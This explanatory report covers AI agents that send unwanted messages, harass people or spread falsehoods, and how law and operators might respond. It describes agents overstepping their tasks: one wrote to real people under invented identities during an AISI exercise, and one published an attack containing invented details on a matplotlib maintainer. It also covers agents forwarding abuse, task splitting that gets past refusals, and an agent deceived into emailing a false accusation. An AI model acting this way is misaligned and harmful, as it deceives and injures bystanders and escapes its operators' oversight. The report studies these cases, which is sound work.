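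A request to stop also has to reach every agent. Valdris decided against writing to one games site after reading that it did not accept AI-generated work, and noted in its memory that Rascal News had said no. But a note in one agent's memory does not restrain the others. Antipov reports that some agents also broke their own promises, saying they would not write again unless they got an answer and then repeating their offers.

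Dutch AI Agency's *Code-as-promise* describes a shared stop list for two agents that send sales emails. When someone asks one agent to stop, it adds the address to the list and immediately notifies the other. If the list fails to load, the software sends nothing, because there is no way to check who has opted out. iLands would need the same arrangement for tens of thousands of agents, preferably built into the mail system so that checking the list does not depend on each agent.

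Even then, the list would cover only one platform. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes an email from an agent called Kudzu, running on somebody's laptop. Its creator had told it to earn money and had spent $147.17 on its computing, but it had earned nothing. The security expert Bruce Schneier published two more unsolicited emails from agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026). The measures Tang was considering would not have stopped any of these emails, because none came through iLands.

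### Harassment, spam or a new nuisance

Someone who receives 40 unwanted appeals in a week might reasonably call it harassment, especially when the messages refer to their own work and some agents continued after promising to stop. But harassment usually involves someone who means to upset the target or persists after being told to stop, and 40 agents that each write once do neither. None of the known emails attacked its recipient, unlike the post that another agent published about a volunteer maintainer of the matplotlib software. The volume was also small compared with the floods of email sent through sign-up forms.

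"Spam" describes the iLands messages better than the AI Village ones. The iLands agents sent large numbers of commercial messages to people who had not asked for them, and the differences in wording hardly matter to the recipient. The thank-you notes from AI Village are harder to classify because they were not selling anything. Whether the recipient agreed to the contact is a better test than the one in emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, which argues that any email is almost certainly spam if no person decided that it should be sent. That test would cover the notes, but not the emails Sloan (2026) complains about in *Laying it on thick*. Those were personalised promotional emails that people had apparently told an AI to write and send to hundreds of strangers, and Sloan found them worse than ordinary mass mailings because they feigned interest in his work. favour_ilands also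 used the recipient's agreement to distinguish its own work from that of the agents that had written to Smith.

These emails are arguably something new. Antipov notes that writing to strangers used to require a person to find each recipient, study their work and compose a letter, which kept the numbers down. Agents remove that effort, but each message still looks as if someone put in the work, so a recipient may have to read several sentences before dismissing it. A flood of emails can also now develop without anyone choosing its target or size, so looking for someone who intended it may be useless.

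But the novelty is easy to exaggerate. iLands set the incentives and controlled the mail system, much like a company that pays salespeople on commission and does not check how they find customers. "Spam" therefore seems the right word for what iLands did, and it usefully places responsibility on the company. AI Village is better described as a careless experiment on people who had not agreed to take part. "Harassment" would be fair for either if its agents kept writing to people who had asked them to stop.

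### Advice to operators

After the agent in the gym case removed a stranger from a waiting list, ASD, Australia's cyber security agency, published advice on 11 August 2026. ASD told individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information, and not to give them broad access or authority to make decisions. It said a person should review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly when the agent may deal with other people or their services. It also warned that an agent may achieve a stated objective through a loophole its user never intended, which researchers call specification gaming.

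Following this advice would probably have prevented most of the emails in both cases. At AI Village, it would have taken a few hours of reading. It would be harder at iLands, whose main attraction is that agents live and work by themselves. A user who had to approve every sales letter might soon lose interest, or approve them all without reading them. The platform's own limits therefore matter more at iLands than the attention of individual users.

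Some companies that supply email to agents already hold operators responsible for what their agents send. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of one such service covers everything sent through a customer's account, including messages that agents trigger automatically, and tells customers to check that their software is not writing to lists of strangers. Other companies provide technical controls. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes rules that let an operator block certain recipients or allow only those on an approved list. The system rejects messages that break these rules before they are sent, regardless of the agent's instructions.

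A more serious incident shows why instructions may not be enough. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a difficult security exercise for agents on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of those runs took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that were directed at real people or organisations. One agent wrote to real people under invented identities to try to persuade them to accept harmful software. Nobody had told it to deceive or contact anyone. The attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

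Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so the total is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off some of the safety filters that ordinary users would have. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve in the intended way, but agents sometimes went outside the exercise even with correct instructions. AISI does not yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

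The AI Village agents were at least doing roughly what their goal suggested. In AISI's exercise, agents contacted strangers as a means of completing a task that did not itself involve such contact. AISI had not told them to avoid it, because it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It now plans to restrict which parts of the internet agents can reach during these exercises and to monitor them as they work, so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint. Such restrictions can also block routes that an email rule misses, since an agent with an open browser can contact people without using the account its operator gave it.

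## Deliberate misuse: what has been documented and what tests show

Some people use language models to send unwanted messages on purpose, unlike the people behind AI Village and iLands, who apparently did not mean to upset anyone. The best-documented case involving web forms is a spam campaign. *AkiraBot*, a 2025 report from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that wrote to at least 80,000 websites, each time with a new message from a language model.

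Spam of this kind is not harassment. There is good evidence that models can do the work of harassing someone through ordinary services and that they sometimes comply when asked, but little evidence of how often they comply. The evidence that people use models for harassment at scale is thin.

### AkiraBot's 80,000 messages

AkiraBot advertised a service for raising websites' search rankings. It targeted small and medium-sized businesses through their contact forms and, in later versions, their live chat boxes. The program copied text from each site and sent it to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini model with an outline of a sales message. The model's reply included a short description of the business, as if the sender had looked at the site.

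Every message here was new, so a filter could not block them by recognizing repeated text. SentinelLABS concluded that the advertised web addresses were now the easiest thing to block, since a spammer has to tell customers where to go. Harassers often have nothing to advertise, so their messages may not contain an address to block.

The program's logs from January 2025 list more than 80,000 sites that accepted a message and about 11,000 that did not. The logs from all versions of the program list more than 420,000 targeted sites, but nobody knows how many of the messages people read.

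AkiraBot spread its messages so widely that each recipient had little to delete, whereas in the floods of 2016 a similar number went to just nine addresses. Its messages went to the businesses whose forms it filled in, so it did not use reflection. Ordinary code did everything except write the text, so it was not an agent. It still shows that one operator can cheaply produce tens of thousands of different messages, which once took either a large staff or a template that filters could recognise.

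OpenAI told SentinelLABS that its policies forbid using its models' output for spam. It disabled the access key involved and said it was still investigating. The oldest files date from September 2024, so the program may have been in use for months before OpenAI disabled the key. GPT-4o mini had little reason to refuse, because each request was for one polite marketing message to one business. The abuse was in how many messages the program sent and how it delivered them, and the model had no information about either.

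### Tests with openly harmful requests

Researchers usually test whether agents refuse by giving them plainly harmful tasks. *AgentHarm* (2024) is a widely used collection of such tasks, each requiring an agent to take several steps with simulated tools. It cites Anthropic's ban on coordinating the harassment of a person or group as an example of what counts as malicious.

Researchers were still building on this collection in 2026. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) ran 176 of its tasks to see whether agents behaved differently when the user mentioned having a mental health condition. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) used 101 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. The pairs are useful because an agent that refuses everything would look very safe on the harmful requests alone. However, the study tested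 five small models, such as GPT-5.4-nano, so its results may not apply to the strongest agents.

### Abuse that looks like an errand

Tests that use openly harmful requests show only whether a model recognises harassment when the user makes the intent clear. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, instead studied agents whose instructions looked harmless. They wrote 300 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer, 12 of them involving harassment. The harm became apparent only from the material on the screen or the result of the task. In some of the harassment tasks, for example, the agent had to forward a message that turned out to be abusive.

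Each agent tried every task three times, and the researchers counted a task as a failure if the agent did something harmful in any attempt. They used GPT-4o to judge most of the results from written descriptions of the harmful actions. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts.

| Agent | Failures on the 12 harassment tasks | Failures on all 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Six open-source models | 100% each | Over 90% each |
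| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 66.7% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 planning, Claude 4.5 Sonnet acting | 100% | 92.7% |

Opus did much better than Sonnet overall but only slightly better on harassment, failing eight tasks to Sonnet's nine. Ding and colleagues found that Opus would read the abuse, even repeat it in its notes, and send it anyway. They suggest that its safety training covered writing harmful content but not passing it on. If they are right, a more capable model will not necessarily do better, because Opus's failures did not come from misunderstanding the message.

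The percentages are imprecise. With only 12 tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Sonnet's harassment figure runs from about 47 to 91 per cent. The scoring rule also makes failure look more frequent than it would be in a single attempt. Nine failed tasks could mean that Sonnet did harm in anywhere from 25 per cent of its attempts, if it failed each task once, to 75 per cent, if it failed them every time. Both Claude models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

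These figures also do not show how often a model would help someone who openly asked it to harass a person. When Ding and colleagues reworded their tasks as explicitly malicious requests, the failure rate fell substantially. On OS-Harm, an older test that includes openly malicious instructions, both Claude models failed about 9 per cent of the tasks. The open-source models, however, never explicitly refused any of the 300 harmless-looking tasks, so they occasionally passed only because they made mistakes or did not finish.

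When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. Dividing the work between models made failures more common. In the combined systems, one model plans the task and gives another small instructions that may not reveal their purpose. Ding and colleagues retested Sonnet on 43 tasks that it had consistently refused when working alone. It failed 27.9 per cent of them when given the original instruction and 79.1 per cent when given the planner's list of small steps instead.

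This suggests that the planning model should check the whole task before dividing it. In a test with 80 tasks, the planner let most through, but it refused 15 when it had to describe each task in a single instruction and only five when it could use up to ten instructions.

Additional safeguards helped unevenly. The researchers chose 50 tasks that Opus had failed every time and told the models to check for harm and refuse if they found it. Opus then failed half of them, and Sonnet's failure rate fell from 98 to 84 per cent. A separate monitoring system called MirrorGuard cut one open-source model's failures from 100 to 24 per cent, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, a rate few users would accept.

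### An agent that spread a false accusation

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and a shared chat server, and invited twenty researchers to try to make the agents misbehave over two weeks. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, covers a situation that desktop tests do not, in which an agent has its own email account and several people can give it instructions.

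One agent, Ash, refused a researcher's request to send an email that appeared to come from someone else's address. It called this unethical and often illegal, and it kept refusing when the researcher described the request as a harmless exercise. Two weeks later, the same researcher posed as Ash's owner and falsely told it that a man was threatening to harm the owner and others. Ash emailed the warning to its whole contact list and to others, and within minutes several recipients were asking what was going on.

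Ash may have treated the requests differently because forging a sender's address is plainly wrong, whereas a warning about a dangerous man is wrong only if it is false. To refuse the warning, Ash would have had to doubt either the story or the identity of the person telling it. A person trying to spread a rumour through someone else's agent therefore doesn't need to ask for anything that sounds like harassment.

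In another test, a researcher tried to get an agent to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, and it refused every version. Shapira and colleagues caution that they were looking for examples of failure and did not measure how often it happens. They had also ignored OpenClaw's security advice that strangers should not be able to give an agent instructions. The false accusation shows that an agent can carry out a smear campaign by email, but not how likely a better-protected agent would be to do so.

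### Thousands of posts from one operator

The security research company 10a Labs studied AI agents outside a laboratory by collecting 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site for agents. The posts cover the site's activity from 28 January to 13 February 2026. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that a language model classified 3.7 per cent of them as toxic, a category that includes insults, harassment and hate speech. The model classified another 12.9 per cent as manipulative and 1.5 per cent as scams or other malicious content.

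The study also found that two accounts published 7,179 posts in several bursts on 31 January, including 4,999 in a single minute. This looked like coordination between agents, but 10a Labs thinks one person probably controlled both accounts and used a program to post through them. Most of the posts repeated a slogan calling for "No more humans", so writing them didn't require a language model. Moltbook introduced a CAPTCHA a few days later.

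These bursts could distort the figure for toxic posts. If the classifier labelled every copy of the slogan as toxic, one person's program produced 5,295 of the 8,453 toxic posts (63 per cent), and the total would reflect how fast a script can post more than how agents usually talk.

The figures have other limits as measures of harassment:

- **Who was posting:** people could post through agent accounts, and one analysis that 10a Labs cites estimated that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.
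- **Who was reading:** the site is for agents, so a rude post there does not necessarily have a human target.
- **How the posts were classified:** the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand and found the labels reliable for toxic content, but less so for manipulation.

Moltbook is therefore good evidence that one operator can flood a site using accounts that are supposed to belong to agents, but not that agents join together to harass someone.

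### False complaints in the vendors' reports

Companies that sell access to models can see their customers' requests, and some publish accounts of the misuse they find. Several cases from 2026 involve false complaints, a tactic closely related to reflection.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The plan included sending complaints to other politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused, but two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

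Other reports that the user asked ChatGPT to edit described similar campaigns against Chinese dissidents. One claimed that operators had filed thousands of complaints with the social network X about a critic named Hui Bo. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had filed them, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025. The restriction is consistent with the claim but does not establish that complaints caused it.

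Nothing in this case shows that an AI agent filed the complaints. The user described a workforce of 300 people in one province and similar teams elsewhere. In the activity OpenAI could see, a model mostly improved the wording of their paperwork. The user also claimed that teams ran other models on their own computers for tasks such as monitoring and writing content, but OpenAI could not check that either.

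In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported a comparable plan against journalists from the Uyghur diaspora. An operator whose work matched the Chinese government's aims used Claude to plan a campaign that included coordinated mass reporting of the journalists. Claude refused some other requests, such as creating fake personas at scale, but helped with detailed plans to suppress Uyghur media. Anthropic does not say that the mass reporting took place.

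The vendors' cases also show that models refuse inconsistently. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned. One group asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, and OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on him. The other obtained large batches of short comments on various subjects, including some intended to harass Chinese dissidents. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced to the two groups received little or no response.

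Anthropic describes a case of impersonation that is its closest example of an agent contacting people on a malicious operator's behalf. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram messages by a real activist. The agent then held political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to software. The operators also sent an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Their aim was political influence, but the case shows that an agent can keep up a deception with many people over an ordinary messaging service.

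### What the vendors cannot see

All of these accounts come from companies describing misuse of their own products. The companies have some reason to emphasise the refusals and bans, though both also disclose failures. Anthropic, for example, says Claude refused to produce a report on people the Chinese authorities wanted to control, then complied when the user rephrased the request.

Vendors often know the scale of a campaign only from the operator's own claims, which may be exaggerated to impress a superior. OpenAI's investigators compared an operator's claims with public posts where they could, but complaints to a platform are not public, so they could not be checked the same way.

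The vendors also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Its seven categories include surveillance, fraud and influence operations, but not harassment. A man who used an agent to pester his former partner would probably not appear in such a report, even if Anthropic had found and closed his account.

A vendor also cannot report on models that people run themselves. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some operators switch to open-source models when its safeguards or bans became too much trouble. Mali's government did so with a surveillance system it had begun to build with Claude. If harassers do the same, a vendor that gets better at stopping them will have fewer cases to report, whether or not harassment declines.

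### Nobody seems to be counting

There appears to be no confirmed public case of someone directing an AI agent to flood a person with messages through ordinary services. Such harassment may be rare, or its victims may have nowhere to report it and no way to tell that an agent was involved. When Matias asked for examples in November 2026, he linked to only one, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). An agent had attacked its author, a matplotlib maintainer, in a blog post rather than with a flood of messages.

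Abuse through AI agents has been harder to count than other kinds because the evidence is split between the model vendor, the intermediary service and the target. By contrast, researchers could find vulnerable time servers by scanning the internet, and Commonwealth Bank could search for abusive payments because it held both the messages and the senders' accounts.

A public register could at least bring together the cases that people notice. To be useful, it would have to record how many messages the target received, which services sent them, and the evidence that an agent was involved. It should also separate deliberate harassment from accidents, and allow for cases where the intent is unknown. It still could not show how common the problem is, because well-known people and software developers are more likely than most to recognise an agent and write about it.

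## The matplotlib case: an agent attacks a volunteer, and the law looks for a person

Matias linked to only one example, the case of Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on his character after he rejected its code. The case involved no intermediary service, but it is a useful test of harassment law because the operator later described the agent's instructions.

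### The rejected code

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and volunteers review proposed changes to it. Coding agents had brought them a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required that a human be able to show they understood each change, as Shambaugh explains on The Shamblog.

An account called MJ Rathbun, run by an OpenClaw agent, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh had reserved that task for beginners. He had spent longer describing it and measuring the benefit than writing the code would have taken, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it. He closed the agent's request as a matter of routine.

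On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it in the discussion of the rejected code. The agent called Shambaugh insecure and prejudiced and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched the web for his past work and personal information to support a charge of hypocrisy, and it presented some invented details as fact. In a second post that day, it listed lessons from the dispute, including to "fight back". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online.

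### How the story spread

Shambaugh replied on his own blog the next day. He estimated on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. That is one person's impression of his own case, but it is plausible that readers who saw only the agent's version believed it. (The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.)

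Then the technology news site Ars Technica published an article with fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. The site admitted that an AI tool had produced them and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Nobody yet knew who ran MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh thought the Ars Technica case showed accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame.

He also considered himself unusually well prepared. He had already recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might come to his house.

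### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked readers to help him work out how the account behaved. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect its public activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share code. The records, which Shambaugh published on The Shamblog, show that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

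No person keeps that up, so software was almost certainly doing the routine work. The records cannot show whether somebody sent the agent a short message in the seventh hour. Shambaugh also tried to plot the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were awake.

### What the operator said

Shambaugh had publicly asked the operator to come forward, anonymously if necessary. About six days after the attack, someone did so in a statement on the agent's blog, without giving a name. Being able to post there is good evidence that this person controlled the agent, but it does not verify the rest of the statement. Shambaugh found clues to the person's location and background but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt.

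According to the statement, reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator set up the agent as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent also had instructions to blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment from another developer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

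The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not". The Decoder, a technology news site, also took the statement as a denial. When the agent reported that its post had been badly received, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running, but gave no reason for this in the statement. After Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, its GitHub account became inactive.

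The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a plain-English file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when two of the more combative lines had appeared. So the operator may not have written the instructions that best explain the attack.

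### Whether a person steered it

Shambaugh personally estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent or got it by prompting an AI in an ordinary chat. To support the first explanation, he points out that the agent researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could have. The posts are also written in a typical AI style, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. He adds that hardly anyone could have predicted that the story would become famous, and that someone looking for a fight would probably have made further attacks.

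Most of this shows that a model wrote the text, which few people dispute, but it is much weaker evidence of who had the idea. Daniel Feenberg, commenting under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. A reader of The Shamblog suspected that the operator was acting out a role through the agent, because the attack was so different in tone from the agent's other posts.

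The operator also had a motive to play down any involvement, could have sent instructions at any point in the 59 hours, and may have invented the soul document. Within two hours of the story going viral, somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, though Shambaugh thinks it was probably opportunists.

The messages between the operator and the agent would largely settle who had the idea for the attack, but they are not public. Shambaugh thought the answer mattered less than people supposed, because easy, untraceable attacks are dangerous whether a person or a program starts them. That is reasonable for somebody deciding how worried to be, but the answer matters a great deal to a prosecutor.

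### Intent under the US stalking statute

The main U.S. federal law is 18 U.S.C. 2261A. Its provision on electronic communication requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. The defendant must also engage in a *course of conduct*, which means at least two acts that show a continuity of purpose. The conduct must either put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause substantial emotional distress. An attempt to cause such distress is enough, as is conduct that would reasonably be expected to cause it.

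A court can consider what a reasonable person would have expected only when it assesses that last element. The first element depends on what the defendant actually wanted, so the law treats the three situations of intent very differently.

An operator who uses an agent to torment someone has the required intent, and using software is no defence. Federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had performed it directly. One reader of The Shamblog wrote that she had deleted a social media page because a stalker had programmed 300 bots to insult her using her personal information. Nobody has confirmed her account, but if it is accurate, the statute fits it well. Proving who controlled the bots would be hard.

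A careless operator does not commit this offence, however foolish the settings. If a retry routine sends a stranger 500 messages, the operator may have caused severe distress without meaning to harass anyone. Ignoring the stranger's complaints could persuade a jury that the operator had come to intend the harm, though knowing about it does not by itself amount to intent.

When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no guilty person. The matplotlib case is an example, if the operator's account is true. In federal statutes, "whoever" covers individuals and organisations such as companies, but not software. A prosecutor would also have to overcome the constitutional protection of free speech, which covers much harsh criticism of how someone runs a public project.

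Defamation law might suit the attack on Shambaugh better, because in the United States a private person can often win by proving that the defendant was negligent about a false statement of fact. But the cruellest lines in the post were guesses about his motives, which courts tend to treat as opinion. Defamation law also wouldn't help someone whose inbox is flooded with booking confirmations, because the confirmations are accurate.

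### What an operator ought to know

The UK's Protection from Harassment Act 1997 is easier to apply to carelessness. In England and Wales, it forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person responsible "knows or ought to know" that it does. A person ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. Harassment includes causing alarm or distress, and conduct towards a single victim must occur on at least two occasions. Courts also expect the behaviour to be oppressive, well beyond ordinary annoyances. A victim can sue for damages or an injunction as well as going to the police.

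In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued for harassment after receiving repeated bills and threats of legal action over money she said she did not owe. British Gas argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The English Court of Appeal rejected this argument because people had programmed the computer. It let her claim go ahead without deciding whether the letters amounted to harassment. The ruling makes it hard to argue that a flood of messages cannot be harassment merely because software sent them.

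The British and American laws lead to much the same result for a malicious operator but differ over a careless one. Someone who sets up an agent to send the same request every minute, knowing that it goes to a real person, could be liable without wishing anyone harm. The case becomes much stronger if the agent keeps running after complaints arrive.

The words "the same information" nevertheless limit what the Act can do about an agent that acts unexpectedly. A court judges the operator by what the operator knew, and an operator who tells an agent "you respond, dont ask me" will know very little. Before the attack on Shambaugh, the operator apparently had no sign that the agent would attack anyone. Afterwards the operator had a warning, but the agent made no further attacks. The known conduct consists of two posts and a link, all around the same time. An English court might well find this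 too little for a course of conduct, even if it thought the operator had behaved badly.

The two-occasion rule also leaves a gap when many agents write to the same person. If 40 users each have an agent that writes once to the same philosopher, no user has acted on two occasions. The company whose system sent all 40 emails is a more plausible defendant, especially once the recipient has complained to it. A help desk that sends one acknowledgement because somebody misused its form rightly faces little risk under the Act.

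### Duties to disclose an AI

Another approach is to require agents to disclose that they are AI, as Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has done since 2 August 2026. That summer the EU postponed other parts of the Act through amendments known as the AI Omnibus, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) both confirm that Article 50 kept its date. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet a separate duty to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission (2026).

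The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI falls on the *provider*, the person or organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings or manage correspondence. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will deal with people, it must design the agent to identify itself as an AI wherever such contact is reasonably likely. A label at the top of an email is acceptable, but neither a line in the terms and conditions nor a hidden watermark is sufficient by itself.

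The guidelines add that an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. This requirement is much more useful against harassment, but its legal basis is weaker. The Commission's summary of Article 50 mentions only the duty to reveal that the system is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Article more narrowly.

The matplotlib case shows why the second disclosure, the operator's name, matters. MJ Rathbun had identified itself as an OpenClaw agent, which is how Shambaugh knew to reject its code. Knowing this also reassured him when the attack appeared, so the first disclosure has some value to a target. But it did not tell him whom to ask to take the post down, and the operator's name would have.

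It is also unclear who the provider of such an agent would be. A free licence does not exempt an AI system from Article 50, but the article places no duty on the makers of free tools and components that are not themselves AI systems. Someone who changes an existing system and puts it into service under a new name can become its provider. The Commission's example is a company that alters a system with new training data, so it is unclear whether a hobbyist with a personality file would also count. The Act exempts purely personal use from its duties on *deployers*, those who use a system, but the provider's duties still apply.

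Article 50 probably does not apply to reflection, because it covers direct interaction between a person and an AI system. If an agent enters a stranger's email address on a restaurant's booking form, the stranger gets an email from the restaurant's ordinary mail software, which is not AI. The agent might have to disclose that it is an AI to restaurant staff who deal with it, but nothing requires the restaurant to tell the stranger.

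Older disclosure laws are narrower. California's bot law, as enacted in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It might cover a sales email from an agent posing as a person, but it would not cover a personal attack by an agent openly identified as an AI.

Even some people who want websites to admit more agents support naming the operator. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that users should generally be free to delegate online tasks, and that in return agents should state their purpose and who authorised them. Malicious operators would prefer not to disclose this, so the duty does most to help people reach careless operators, whose agents would identify them by default.

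### Rulings on access and unwanted email

By early December 2026 there appeared to be no court ruling on harassment by an AI agent, and no public enforcement action over the attack on Shambaugh. The Commission and national authorities gained most of their enforcement powers under the AI Act only in August.

In a closely watched American case about access to websites, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon for its users, and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. Pattison and colleagues see a rule emerging under the federal computer crime law that an agent needs permission from both the user and the website. Such a rule could help a booking service that wants to exclude agents, but it would give no rights to a stranger whom the service contacts at an agent's request.

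An earlier decision, *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), is closer to email flooding. A man had sent mass emails to tens of thousands of Intel's employees, and Intel claimed that he had trespassed on its computers. The California Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had neither damaged nor impaired its servers. In most of the floods described so far, the mail system also kept working but the recipient could not cope, so a claim based on harm to machines fits them poorly.

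### Who should answer for an agent

Even if nobody intended the harm, the model vendor, the supplier of the agent software (the *agent platform*) or the operator may have had a duty to prevent it.

The case for holding the vendor responsible is that its model composed the attack, and that improving the model's training once would protect people from every operator who uses it. Vendors are also easy to find and can afford to pay damages. Shambaugh thought that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked through their websites, so safeguards are evidently possible. But the vendor often sees too little to recognise the harm. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no vendor saw everything the agent did. Heavy liability would also push vendors to monitor all their customers more closely, and people who run models on their own computers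 would escape that monitoring.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this division a "many-hands problem". The AI Act splits duties among the company that supplies the model, the one that builds the system and the one that uses it, and relies on them to share information. Agents make this sharing harder because each party sees less of what the others need to know. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act itself gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, although a voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models sets out extensive precautions.

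Agent platforms choose the default settings. OpenClaw by default invited the agent to rewrite its own personality, and this agent's set-up did not require approval before it published a post about a named person. A commenter on The Shamblog, who was promoting a rival framework, similarly said that the only safeguard was a text file the agent could edit. A platform can fix such a default for everyone, while thousands of separate operators will not all think to change it.

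The main objection to making developers liable for every misuse is that it could deter volunteers from publishing free software. OpenClaw already runs on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, where its developers cannot supervise or stop it. The objection is much weaker for a company like iLands, which ran its agents' mail system and could have stopped the messages itself. The EU's new product liability directive makes a similar distinction. As adopted in 2024, it treats software as a product from 9 December 2026 but exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but probably not the ordinary distress of receiving many unwanted emails.

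Feenberg would blame the operator, since an AI can no more take responsibility than a typewriter can. The comparison is too simple, because a typewriter does not look up a stranger's history and decide what to write about it. A better argument for blaming the operator is that they choose the task, hold the accounts and can turn the agent off. They will also have little reason to check on it if other people suffer the consequences of its mistakes.

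A comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed this on the grounds that a boss can discipline or dismiss a human employee, whereas an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a line to its instructions. But an operator can do far more to a program than an employer can to an employee, and this agent's operator could have stopped it on the day of the attack.

A fairer objection is that the instructions were fairly mild, and few people would have predicted that they would lead to a public attack. Holding operators liable for everything their agents do would be harsh on hobbyists who took sensible care. It would be more proportionate to require operators to check what their agents publish or send to strangers, and to stop them promptly when someone complains. On the published account, MJ Rathbun's operator failed to do either.

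Shambaugh also wants operators to be liable, but together with rules that make agents traceable to their owners and require online platforms to enforce that traceability. Without those rules, operator liability would have helped him little. He learned about the person behind MJ Rathbun mainly because that person chose to write publicly, and he has never published a name.

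## Tracing an agent to its operator through the model vendor's logs

MJ Rathbun's operator came forward, but most targets cannot count on that. Chocron and colleagues propose tracing an agent without its operator's help by searching the model vendor's logs.

### Two halves of a record

For each call to its model, a vendor can log what the agent sent, what the model returned, the time and the customer's account, but not what the agent then did. The target has evidence only of the agent's actions, and the target and the vendor have no established way to work out which of the vendor's millions of accounts was responsible.

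Other clues seldom identify the operator. A network address leads at best to a hosting company, and the email or social media account the agent used may be disposable. Researchers can sometimes tell which model wrote a text, for instance from a *watermark* (a statistical pattern built into the model's output), but many customers use the same model. A court can order a vendor to hand over records, but investigators must first know which vendor to ask and roughly which session (one agent's run of calls to the model) they need.

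### Planting a marker

Chocron and colleagues would supply the missing link by putting something recognisable into the agent's reading matter. They call this marker a *canary*. The procedure has four steps:

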